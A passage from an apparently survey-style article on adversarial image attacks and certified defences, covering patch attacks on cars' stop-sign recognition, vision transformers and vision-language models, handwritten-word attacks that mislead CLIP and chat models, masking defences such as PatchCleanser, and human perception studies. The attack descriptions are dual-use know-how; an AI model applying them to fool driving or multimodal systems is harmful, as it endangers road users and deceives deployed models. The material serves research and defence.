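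Of 30 combinations of method, training detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from one of the cars every time. The original papers had tested whether the patches transferred to other research models and reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the cars, the overall rate was 6.67%, and a method with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% never worked.

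Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major factor. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A patch that hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but a fake sign that registers with a probability of 10% at each moment succeeds 65% of the time.

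Some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time when memory was taken into account, even with white-box access. But memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures on the road. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks defeated had memory for stop signs. Differences between the detectors used to train the attacks and the cars' own software probably matter at least as much.

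Fake signs have worked better, as expected from the memory argument. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that look like logos or street art but that recognition systems detect as traffic signs. It reports high success against the systems in production cars from two brands.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each tile of the image, often 16 by 16 pixels, by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The layer computes the weights, called attention, as

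A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where the rows of Q and K come from the tokens, d is the length of a row, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes how a patch exploits this. The attacker chooses pixels that raise the weights on the patch's own token, so that its content dominates the class token, from which the network reads off the label. A convolutional network has no such shortcut, since its early layers combine only nearby pixels.

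Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a transformer, DeiT-small, with a ResNet-50 of similar size trained in exactly the same way. The table gives the percentage of images on which each network failed when the attacker could replace one to four tiles, each covering 0.5% of the image.

| Tiles replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
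| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |

Ordinary damage such as noise or blur affected the transformer less than the ResNet, the reverse of the result for adversarial patches. When Gu and colleagues damaged 96 of the 196 tiles, the transformer failed on 7.4% of images and the ResNet on 18.2%. They attribute both results to attention, which can shift away from a blurred tile but also towards an adversarial one. Gradient maps are consistent with this explanation, since a one-tile patch accounted for about 2% of the total gradient in the transformer, four times its share of the area, but only 0.4% in the ResNet.

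The attack relied on the patches lining up exactly with the tiles, which was a weakness in practice. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), Gu and colleagues found that shifting a patch by one pixel sharply reduced its success. The shift spreads the patch over neighbouring tiles and changes what each token contains.

Larger patches trained at random positions avoid this problem. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four transformers that they had fine-tuned to decide whether a picture shows a person. The patches made the networks miss the person in 40% to 99.97% of cases. The most resistant network, which failed 40% of the time, was trained on a larger image collection than an otherwise similar one that failed 66% of the time. But the patches measured 30% to 60% of the image size, large enough to hide much of a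 person, so some failures may have occurred because the patch covered the person.

### Models that combine images and text

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, separate the effect of a patch's adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. They tested five small vision-language models and six object detectors on finding a person in a photograph, with a patch over the middle of the body. They first tested each model with a plain grey square in place of the patch and kept only the images in which it still found the person. The attack's score is the share of these images on which the model fails with the real patch. Each model had its own universal patch, trained with white-box access.

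| Model | Type | Failures | Failures with no box drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| YOLO-World | detector | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% |

The table includes the most and least vulnerable models of each type, and the two ranges overlap widely. In the remaining failures, the model drew a box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider these potentially more dangerous, because a robot's planning software can detect a missing box but not a misplaced one. They added all the patches digitally, so the figures do not account for any effectiveness lost in printing.

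Universal patches are harder to make for large vision-language models, which answer in words. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) found that patches fitted to each image worked much better than universal ones within the same limits, because the most sensitive regions are in different places in each image. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a universal patch for infrared cameras lowered a captioning score for the model LLaVA-1.6 from 68.0 to 52.8. An ordinary QR code lowered it to 61.1, so nearly half of the drop came from adding any bold pattern.

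Handwritten words can also mislead models trained on pictures with captions. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi", and asked models whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. For comparison, they made a second version with the handwriting covered in the note's colour, and a third with the word typed back in digitally. Across 99 models that match images to text, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table gives percentage accuracy for one of these models, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, and for six models that answer in words.

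| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

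Both LLaVA models use the CLIP network in the first row to process images, so the larger one's advantage probably comes from its language model. The question makes the attack easier because the written word is one of only two possible answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Unlike optimised patches, the words lost little of their effect when photographed. For most of the models in the table, handwriting was about as effective as digital text. A word stays legible when the angle, the lighting or the printer's colours change. The attacker also needs no gradients and no access to the model.

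## Provable defences against patches

A patch can change the pixels it covers without limit, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In a norm ball, every pixel may have changed a little, so the defender cannot fully trust any part of the image. If a patch covers 2% of a photograph, the other 98% is reliable evidence, although the defender does not know which 98%. This makes proofs possible, because the defender can classify many partial views of the image and work out how many a single patch could affect.

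### Failed defences and the first proofs

The first defences were designed to find the patch and erase it. Digital watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, looks for a dense cluster of pixels that strongly affect the loss and masks it. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, darkens pixels where brightness changes sharply, because patches tend to contain many such changes.

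In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking on ImageNet with 42-by-42 patches in the corners of the image. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, accuracy was 78% with local gradient smoothing and 56% with digital watermarking. They then attacked each defence together with the network, computing gradients through the smoothing step for local gradient smoothing. Digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if its masking step left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, respectively.

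Chiang and colleagues then used interval bound propagation. For a fixed patch position, the set of patched images is exactly a box: each pixel under the patch has an interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its value. The defender propagates this box through the network for every position and certifies the image if the correct class is guaranteed the highest score each time. A 5-by-5 patch has 28², or 784, possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. For each position, only 25 of the 1,024 pixels have wide intervals, whereas in the Wasserstein ball every pixel does.

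As with norm balls, the network has to learn to keep the bounds tight, which makes training slow. Training on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days for the largest network, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on a few positions at a time. On CIFAR-10, it reached 30.3% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches and 47.8% accuracy on unaltered images. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

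### Voting over small views

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that shows the classifier one narrow column of the image at a time and replaces the rest with a special value that no real pixel can have. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 such columns, one starting at each pixel across its width, and columns that run off the right edge continue on the left. The classifier labels each column, and the defence returns the most common label.

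To prove that a patch cannot change the result, we need to count the columns it can touch. Suppose the columns are s pixels wide, and the patch is m pixels wide and starts at pixel b. A column overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere from b − s + 1 to b + m − 1, which gives m + s − 1 columns. In each of them, the worst the attacker can do is remove a vote for the correct label and add one for a rival, which cuts the lead by two. The correct label therefore wins whatever the patch contains if

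votes for the correct label − votes for any rival > 2(m + s − 1)

With m = 5 and s = 4, the patch touches 8 of the 32 columns, so the lead must exceed 16. A vote of 25 to 7 is enough, since the attacker can only reduce it to 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a tie, which is safe only if the tie-breaking rule favours the correct label.

The views can also be s-by-s blocks, of which an m-by-m patch touches (m + s − 1)². In either case, keeping the visible pixels together makes a view less likely to include part of the patch. For example, if an 8-by-8 image contains a 3-by-3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps it in only 16 of 64 positions, or 25%.

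Using columns or blocks also keeps the number of views small. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, against scattered pixel changes, showed the classifier 45 random pixels of a 784-pixel digit. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so the defender could classify only a random sample of the views. With 32 columns, the defender can classify every view, which makes the guarantee certain instead of statistical and gives derandomised smoothing its name. On CIFAR-10, removing the sampling raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

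The final version also lets the classifier abstain when a column contains too little information, or vote for several labels at once. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, where many columns are entirely black, it raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%.

Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5-by-5 patches, nearly twice as many as interval bounds, and correctly labelled 83.8% of unaltered images. Interval bounds were slightly better on MNIST. On ImageNet with 42-by-42 patches, derandomised smoothing certified only 13.9% of images and correctly labelled 44.6% of unaltered ones.

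Narrow views limit accuracy on ImageNet because a thin slice of a photograph often does not show what the picture contains. PatchGuard, another early defence, has the same limitation. It uses networks in which each internal feature depends on a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and it combines the features in a way that tolerates this corruption. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that no earlier provable defence labelled more than about 55% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, so their certified accuracy could not exceed that figure either.

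Smoothed vision transformers keep the voting scheme but replace the convolutional network with a transformer. A transformer can leave out the hidden tiles, which probably makes it better suited to partial views. *MRCert*, by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), lists 69.3% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 38.3% certified accuracy for 32-pixel patches. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), smoothed vision transformers also need less computation.

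### Masking the image twice

PatchCleanser reverses the approach of derandomised smoothing by hiding a small part of the image and classifying the rest, so it works with any ordinary image classifier.

The defender first builds a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the masks start s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and are p + s − 1 pixels wide. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and the width is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. For example, the first mask covers any patch that starts from pixel 0 to 32, and the second covers any that starts from 33 to 65. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks in total.

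A simple majority vote over the 36 masked images would not be safe, because most masks leave at least part of the patch visible. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round of masks to decide which label to trust:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify the results. If the label never changes, return it.
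3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the correct label if the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, which is equivalent to a single mask.

Suppose the attacker adds a patch, and let H be a mask that hides it. With H in place, the classifier receives exactly the same input as it would without the attack, so its label is correct whether or not there is a second mask. It follows that no step can return a wrong label:

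- In step 1, H gives the correct label, so if all the labels agree, they are all correct.
- In step 2, suppose a mask M gives a wrong label. Adding H restores the correct one, so the label changes and M fails the test.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the most common label were wrong. But H would then be one of the masks tested in step 2. It would pass, because every label with H in place is correct, and the procedure would already have returned the correct label.

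To certify a test image, the defender checks the unpatched version under every pair of masks. This takes 666 checks, 630 for pairs of different masks (36 × 35 / 2) and 36 for single masks. Classifying an image usually takes fewer runs, because the first 36 normally agree on the label if the image is unpatched. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 0.67 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.7 seconds for derandomised smoothing. Using fewer masks saves time, but each has to be larger. With four, each would have to be 128 pixels wide. The fastest setting they tested took 0.08 seconds per image and reduced certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

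The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet for square patches that cover 1%, 2% or 3% of the image. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2%. Accuracy on unaltered images varies slightly with the patch size the defence is designed for, and the figures shown are for 2%. The figures for the smoothed transformer come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from Xiang and colleagues.

| Defence | Unaltered | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
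|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3 | – | 38.3 | – |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

With the vision transformer, PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images was within one percentage point of the undefended network's 84.8%. Certified accuracy fell as the patch grew, to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. An image fails certification if the classifier makes a mistake under any pair of masks, although an attacker may have no way to exploit that mistake.

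### What the defender must know in advance

The masks have to cover every patch the attacker might use, so the defender needs to know the maximum size, the shape and the number of patches. Size is measured in image pixels, so a sticker may be within the limit when photographed from across the street and exceed it close up.

Overestimating the patch size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. Masks built for a 64-pixel patch also cover a 32-pixel one, but certified accuracy is then about 46% instead of 62%. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender underestimates the size.

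Masks built for a square also hide any shape that fits inside it, but not a long strip of the same area. A patch covering 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image could be a 22-by-22 square or a strip two pixels high across the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet pictures, defending against all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares alone. Column voting covers patches of any height, because only a patch's width affects how many votes it can change.

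The effect of patch shape on interval-bound certification depends on the dataset. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained against 5-by-5 squares and certified them against straight lines of 25 pixels. Certified accuracy fell from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.7% to 32.4% on MNIST.

A second patch makes certification much harder. The defender needs two masks to hide both patches, so the proof requires correct labels under every combination of up to four masks. A set of 36 masks then requires 66,711 checks instead of 666. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of images against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about patch size and placement often fail in practice, for example in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular and spread over several regions.

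### A single round of masks

*CertMask* omits PatchCleanser's second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any given patch. If the predicted labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser.

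That figure should probably not count as certified accuracy in the usual sense. The paper proves that the masks hide every patch k times, but it does not prove that the voting rule returns the correct label. Suppose there are 1,176 masks, k is 6 and the picture shows a dog. The six masks that hide the patch give "dog". If one other masked image also gives "dog" and the other 1,169 give "cat", then "dog" has seven votes instead of six, so the rule returns "cat". Such a patch may be hard to make, but the proofs do not rule it out.

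If every single-mask label is correct on the unpatched image, the attacker cannot make all the labels agree on a wrong answer, so the masks still guarantee that the defender can detect the attack. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that only raises an alarm, reached 74.3% under this weaker standard when Xiang and colleagues tested it with 2% patches. This is close to the figure for CertMask.

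CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst-case computation grows with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. For 2% patches, it uses 48-pixel masks with k = 6, which by its own formula requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Covering each patch only once would reduce this to 196. PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times on a typical unpatched image and at most 666 times. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose worst-case computation is proportional to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

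### Several labels in one picture

Many systems have to list everything in a scene instead of choosing one label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no classification and applies a single-label defence, in this case PatchCleanser, to each. Each run of the network on a masked image produces predictions for every label, so handling many labels adds little computation.

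Certifying each label separately underestimates robustness when there is only one patch. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels passes certification. A patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. No single patch can do both, so at least one label survives wherever the attacker places it. Jacob and colleagues record which patch positions threaten each label and find the position that threatens the most labels at once.

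The performance measure is average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of reported labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier reports. The table gives results for 2% patches on two collections of everyday scenes, MS-COCO with 80 possible labels and PASCAL VOC with 20.

| | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
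| No defence, unaltered images | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, unaltered images | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| PatchDEMUX, certified | 44.9% | 56.0% |

On MS-COCO, tracking the positions raised certified performance from 41.8% to 44.9%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the large gap between ordinary and certified performance partly to small objects, which a mask can hide completely.

### Images that arrive with a patch

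PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an unpatched image with a known label. In use, images arrive without labels and may already contain a patch. The defence still returns the correct label if the unpatched image would have passed all the certificate's checks, but the defender cannot run those checks without that image.

The defender could instead require the received image to get the same label under every pair of masks as it gets without masks. But if the original image would have passed this test, adding a patch that fools the classifier always makes it fail, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. The defender can therefore never certify these successfully attacked images, which are the ones that matter most.

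MRCert solves this by using more masks. It checks whether the defence would return the same label for the received image and for every image that differs from it by one patch. If so, that label is also the one the defence would have given the original, unpatched image, which is one of those images. Some of the others contain two patches, the real one and a hypothetical one, so two masks are not enough.

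MRCert first checks whether the received image keeps its label under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert treats the image as unpatched, and certifies it if the label also stays the same under every set of three masks. If it doesn't, MRCert looks for a mask that may have covered a patch, and certifies the result if the label under that mask stays the same when any three further masks are added.

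The table gives results on ImageNet as percentages. PatchCURE is a later, more efficient masking defence from the same line of work as PatchCleanser. The last column gives the share of test images for which the defence can certify both the original and every patched version.

| Defence and patch size | Unaltered | Certified before an attack | Certified before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
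| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. A certified label can still be wrong, because the proof only shows that it matches the label predicted for the original image. The proof also assumes that the received image contains at most one patch of the expected size.

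### Traffic signs

Masking works on ordinary photographs because the classifier can usually recognise a partly hidden dog, but the class of a traffic sign often depends on a small symbol in the centre. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 German road signs from 43 classes, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A ResNet-50 labelled 99.2% of the unaltered signs correctly without the defence and 96.1% with it, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. A smaller network had a certified accuracy of 1.7%.

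The position of the masks explains most of the failures. The smaller network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border, and between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. A single wrong label among the 666 checks prevents certification. None of the 651 speed limit signs passed, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Mask-aware training hides part of every training image with two masks from the defence's set. Half the time, the first mask comes from the central 16 positions, and otherwise from any position. The network learns to use whatever remains visible. The defence does not change, so the proof still holds. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. With the defence in place, the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

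Saxena and colleagues also tested digital patches optimised against the undefended networks. These reduced the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.6%, and adding PatchCleanser lowered it further, to 74.6%. With mask-aware training and PatchCleanser, accuracy was 85.7%. An attacker who also targeted the defence could probably reduce accuracy further, but could not push it below the certified 60.0% on these signs.

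The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using the defence's own masks, because the baseline on traffic signs was trained without Cutout, which hides random squares of the training images. Xiang and colleagues normally train PatchCleanser's networks with Cutout, and it might have achieved part of the gain. Some signs may be impossible to certify however the network is trained, because two neighbouring masks can hide all the digits.

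## Whether people notice the changes

Imperceptibility is the strictest of the three demands researchers make of adversarial examples, because a person who cannot tell an altered image from the original will give it the same label and find nothing suspicious in it. The other two demands, that the label stays the same and that the image raises no suspicion, are independent of each other. A photograph tilted by 30° keeps its label but looks odd, while a well-made fake speed limit sign looks normal but shows the wrong limit.

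Imperceptibility, label preservation and inconspicuousness require different experiments. Researchers can test imperceptibility by showing people the original and altered images and asking which one has changed. They can test label preservation by showing only the altered image and asking what it shows. Inconspicuousness is harder to test because participants must have no reason to expect an alteration, so researchers have to wait and see whether anyone mentions it.

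### Which limit serves which demand

| Perturbation set | Limit | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Size of the pixel changes | Imperceptible |
| Rotations and shifts | Range of angles and distances | Label-preserving |
| Flow field | Longest displacement | Imperceptible, if well below a pixel |
| Flow field | Smoothness | Label-preserving |
| Wasserstein ball | Transport cost | Imperceptible, but only loosely |
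| Patch | Area | Label-preserving |

Limiting the angle of a rotation keeps the label correct, since a half-turn would make a 6 into a 9. Requiring a flow field to be smooth keeps outlines unbroken, so a bent bicycle still looks like a bicycle. A smooth change can still be noticeable, though, since even a large shift of the whole picture is perfectly smooth.

A small Wasserstein distance usually means a small change, but the attacker can concentrate that change in a few pixels. Limiting a patch's area leaves most of the object visible, which helps preserve the label, but the patch is still conspicuous unless the attacker also disguises it.

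### Small pixel changes that alter the label

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether closeness in a pixel norm preserves the label. They showed each of 399 online participants 25 small images and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples made only to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. All the altered images were close to their originals by the standards of earlier papers.

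In the third group, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels, or roughly 30 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Random guessing would have given 10%, so people saw a different digit rather than just being confused. Sharif and colleagues drew the same general conclusion for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

They point out that this does not make ordinary adversarial examples misleading to people, because an attacker who only wants to fool a network has no reason to make the image look like a different digit. The finding matters more for defenders, because if a norm ball contains images that people label differently, a network trained to give them all the same label will learn to label some of them incorrectly by human judgment.

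When people must always choose a label, accuracy alone can be hard to interpret because a lucky guess counts as recognition. The test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten labels.

### When a change becomes visible

People notice many changes to an image long before they would label it differently. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* directly measured the point at which people notice a change. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time until they could just see it. They could also step back to the original. The study enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

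The experiment used ten kinds of change, including two made by gradient attacks. If a distance measure matched human perception, people would notice all ten at the same distance from the original. The pixel norms failed this test badly. For the panda, the median ℓ1 distance (the sum of all the pixel changes) at which people noticed the change was 1,068,581 for the fast gradient sign method and 8,928 for a change to 96 scattered pixels.

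Two of the changes altered 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal amounts, so every pixel norm gives them the same size at the same strength. People noticed the change at a median of 62 on the 0-to-255 scale when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No formula that ignores where the pixels are, including any pixel norm, can explain this difference.

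The study also rejected the earth mover's distance, but this is weak evidence about the Wasserstein ball. The study's formula treats the images as histograms and measures moves along a single line, so it may not have measured movement across the picture. Participants were also told that no rotation or cropping would occur, and none of the ten changes moved any content. The study therefore did not test whether transport cost matches what people see when content moves.

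The results suggest that sparse Wasserstein attacks are visible. For the panda, the median participant noticed 96 scattered pixels once their brightness had changed by 31, or 12% of the range. In a uniformly mid-grey image 224 pixels wide, the radius of 0.005 that Wu and colleagues used on ImageNet lets an attacker turn 250 pixels black and 250 of their neighbours white, which most people would probably see.

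A neural-network distance did no better. In the macaw photograph, scattered red dots became visible at a median distance of 1.8, while a PGD attack became visible only at 13.6. An attack is designed to disturb a network's internal values, so such a distance can overstate how visible the attack is. The LPIPS scores of flow attacks may be biased in the same way, though probably less, since LPIPS is calibrated against human judgements.

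The ℓ3 norm, which weights large changes more heavily than ℓ2 but less heavily than ℓ∞, was the best match of all the measures. Even so, it varied a good deal between kinds of change.

### How much depends on the viewing conditions

The ℓ1 figure for the panda also shows how visible ordinary adversarial noise is. It averages about 4/255 across the photograph's 268,203 colour values, half the usual limit of 8/255. But these participants could switch between the two versions, which makes small differences much easier to see.

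Results differ for other tasks. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate the person. Volunteers who tried to identify the altered photograph in each pair did no better than chance at a noise level of 4/255. At 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time, about what we would expect if they saw the change in a fifth of the pairs and guessed in the rest.

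In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people judged images one at a time, and half of the images were altered. They labelled 27.4% of the altered images "perturbed" at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. These studies used different pictures and different noise, but the order of their results makes sense, because people notice less when it is harder to compare an image with its original. Changes of up to 8/255 are therefore imperceptible only under some viewing conditions.

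The same paper compared four attacks, each with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so changes within the same ℓ∞ limit can differ greatly in visibility. These percentages are not detection rates, because having to pick 20 of the 40 images forced the average to be 50%. The participants also believed that half of the images were unaltered, when all 40 had been attacked.

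In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six gradient attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. In a laboratory, 18 people compared each of the 360 results with its original and rated the difference on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The table gives the rank correlation between each distance measure and the average ratings, ignoring the sign. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the images in the same order as the average ratings did.

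| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 |
| SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 |
| MAD, a measure modelled on human vision | 0.973 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable, but their results are strong evidence only against ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm ordered the images better than SSIM and nearly as well as MAD. This is compatible with the key-press study, which deliberately varied the position and shape of the change. The six attacks in Fezza and colleagues' study all followed the gradient of the same network and produced broadly similar noise, at strengths ranging from invisible to severe, so the ratings probably depended mostly on the amount of noise. The ℓ2 norm seems to work for comparing similar kinds of noise but not different kinds of change. Neither study included a bent or rotated image.

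*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used human judgment instead of a formula to guide the attack. An evolutionary search proposes up to 20 altered images, a person picks those that look closest to the original, and the search generates new candidates from them. In the experiments, around ten rounds of picking were enough to find an image that the classifier got wrong. Different people made similar choices, which sometimes differed from the images closest under the ℓ1 norm. The method also worked on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. But even the closest of the proposed images may still differ noticeably from the original.

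### The realism test for bent images

The main evidence on whether people notice flow-field changes comes from Xiao and colleagues, who tested 600 photographs altered by stAdv. Participants saw each original beside its altered version for two seconds, then had unlimited time to say which had looked more realistic. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers, and none judged more than 50 pairs.

People chose the bent image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 percentage points). Perfectly realistic images would score 50%, so people preferred the originals slightly more often than chance. They would have produced the same result by recognising the bent image in 6% of the pairs and guessing in the rest.

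However, the question was about realism, not whether the images differed. If one photograph were the mirror image of the other, everyone would see the difference, but both would look equally realistic and the score would be about 50%. A score near 50% therefore doesn't rule out visible changes that look natural, which a smooth flow field might produce.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) unintentionally demonstrate this in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. One of their attacks recolours objects plausibly, for example by changing an umbrella's colour. In one version, the largest change to any colour value in an image averaged 0.45 of the full range, but people still chose the recoloured image as the realistic one 47.3% of the time. That is practically the same as stAdv's score, even though the changes should be obvious next to the original.

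Answers to the question do depend on whether the changes look wrong. When Bhattad and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ size of an ordinary pixel attack from about 0.05 to 0.35, the attack's score fell from about 50% to 33%. We can therefore conclude from Xiao and colleagues' result that stAdv's images rarely look damaged.

An average near 50% can also hide large differences. For one pixel attack, the average over ten classes was 50%, but people chose the altered image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and only 27% when it showed a photocopier. Bhattad and colleagues apparently paired altered photographs with unaltered ones of other subjects, so their scores partly reflect which subjects people like. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by showing two versions of the same scene. Bhattad and colleagues also list a score of 0.470 for stAdv, but this is probably the original figure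 repeated, not a second measurement, because they leave stAdv out of their detailed table of user results.

Whether people notice the changes also depends on the size of the deformation. Xiao and colleagues appear to have used photographs for which they had tuned the smoothness weight to minimize the bending. Their result does not apply to stAdv at other settings or to bent digits, which needed far larger displacements.

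Asking people directly whether an image has been modified would be more conclusive. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial examples that aren't limited by a norm, asks people to rate 106 images on a five-point scale from "Definitely Modified" to "Definitely Real". It mixes real and altered images and includes attention checks. The scale separates people who are unsure from people who are confident but wrong, which a forced choice between two images cannot do.

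### Disguising a patch

Brown and colleagues justify their plainly visible patches by arguing that many systems run without anyone checking each image, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

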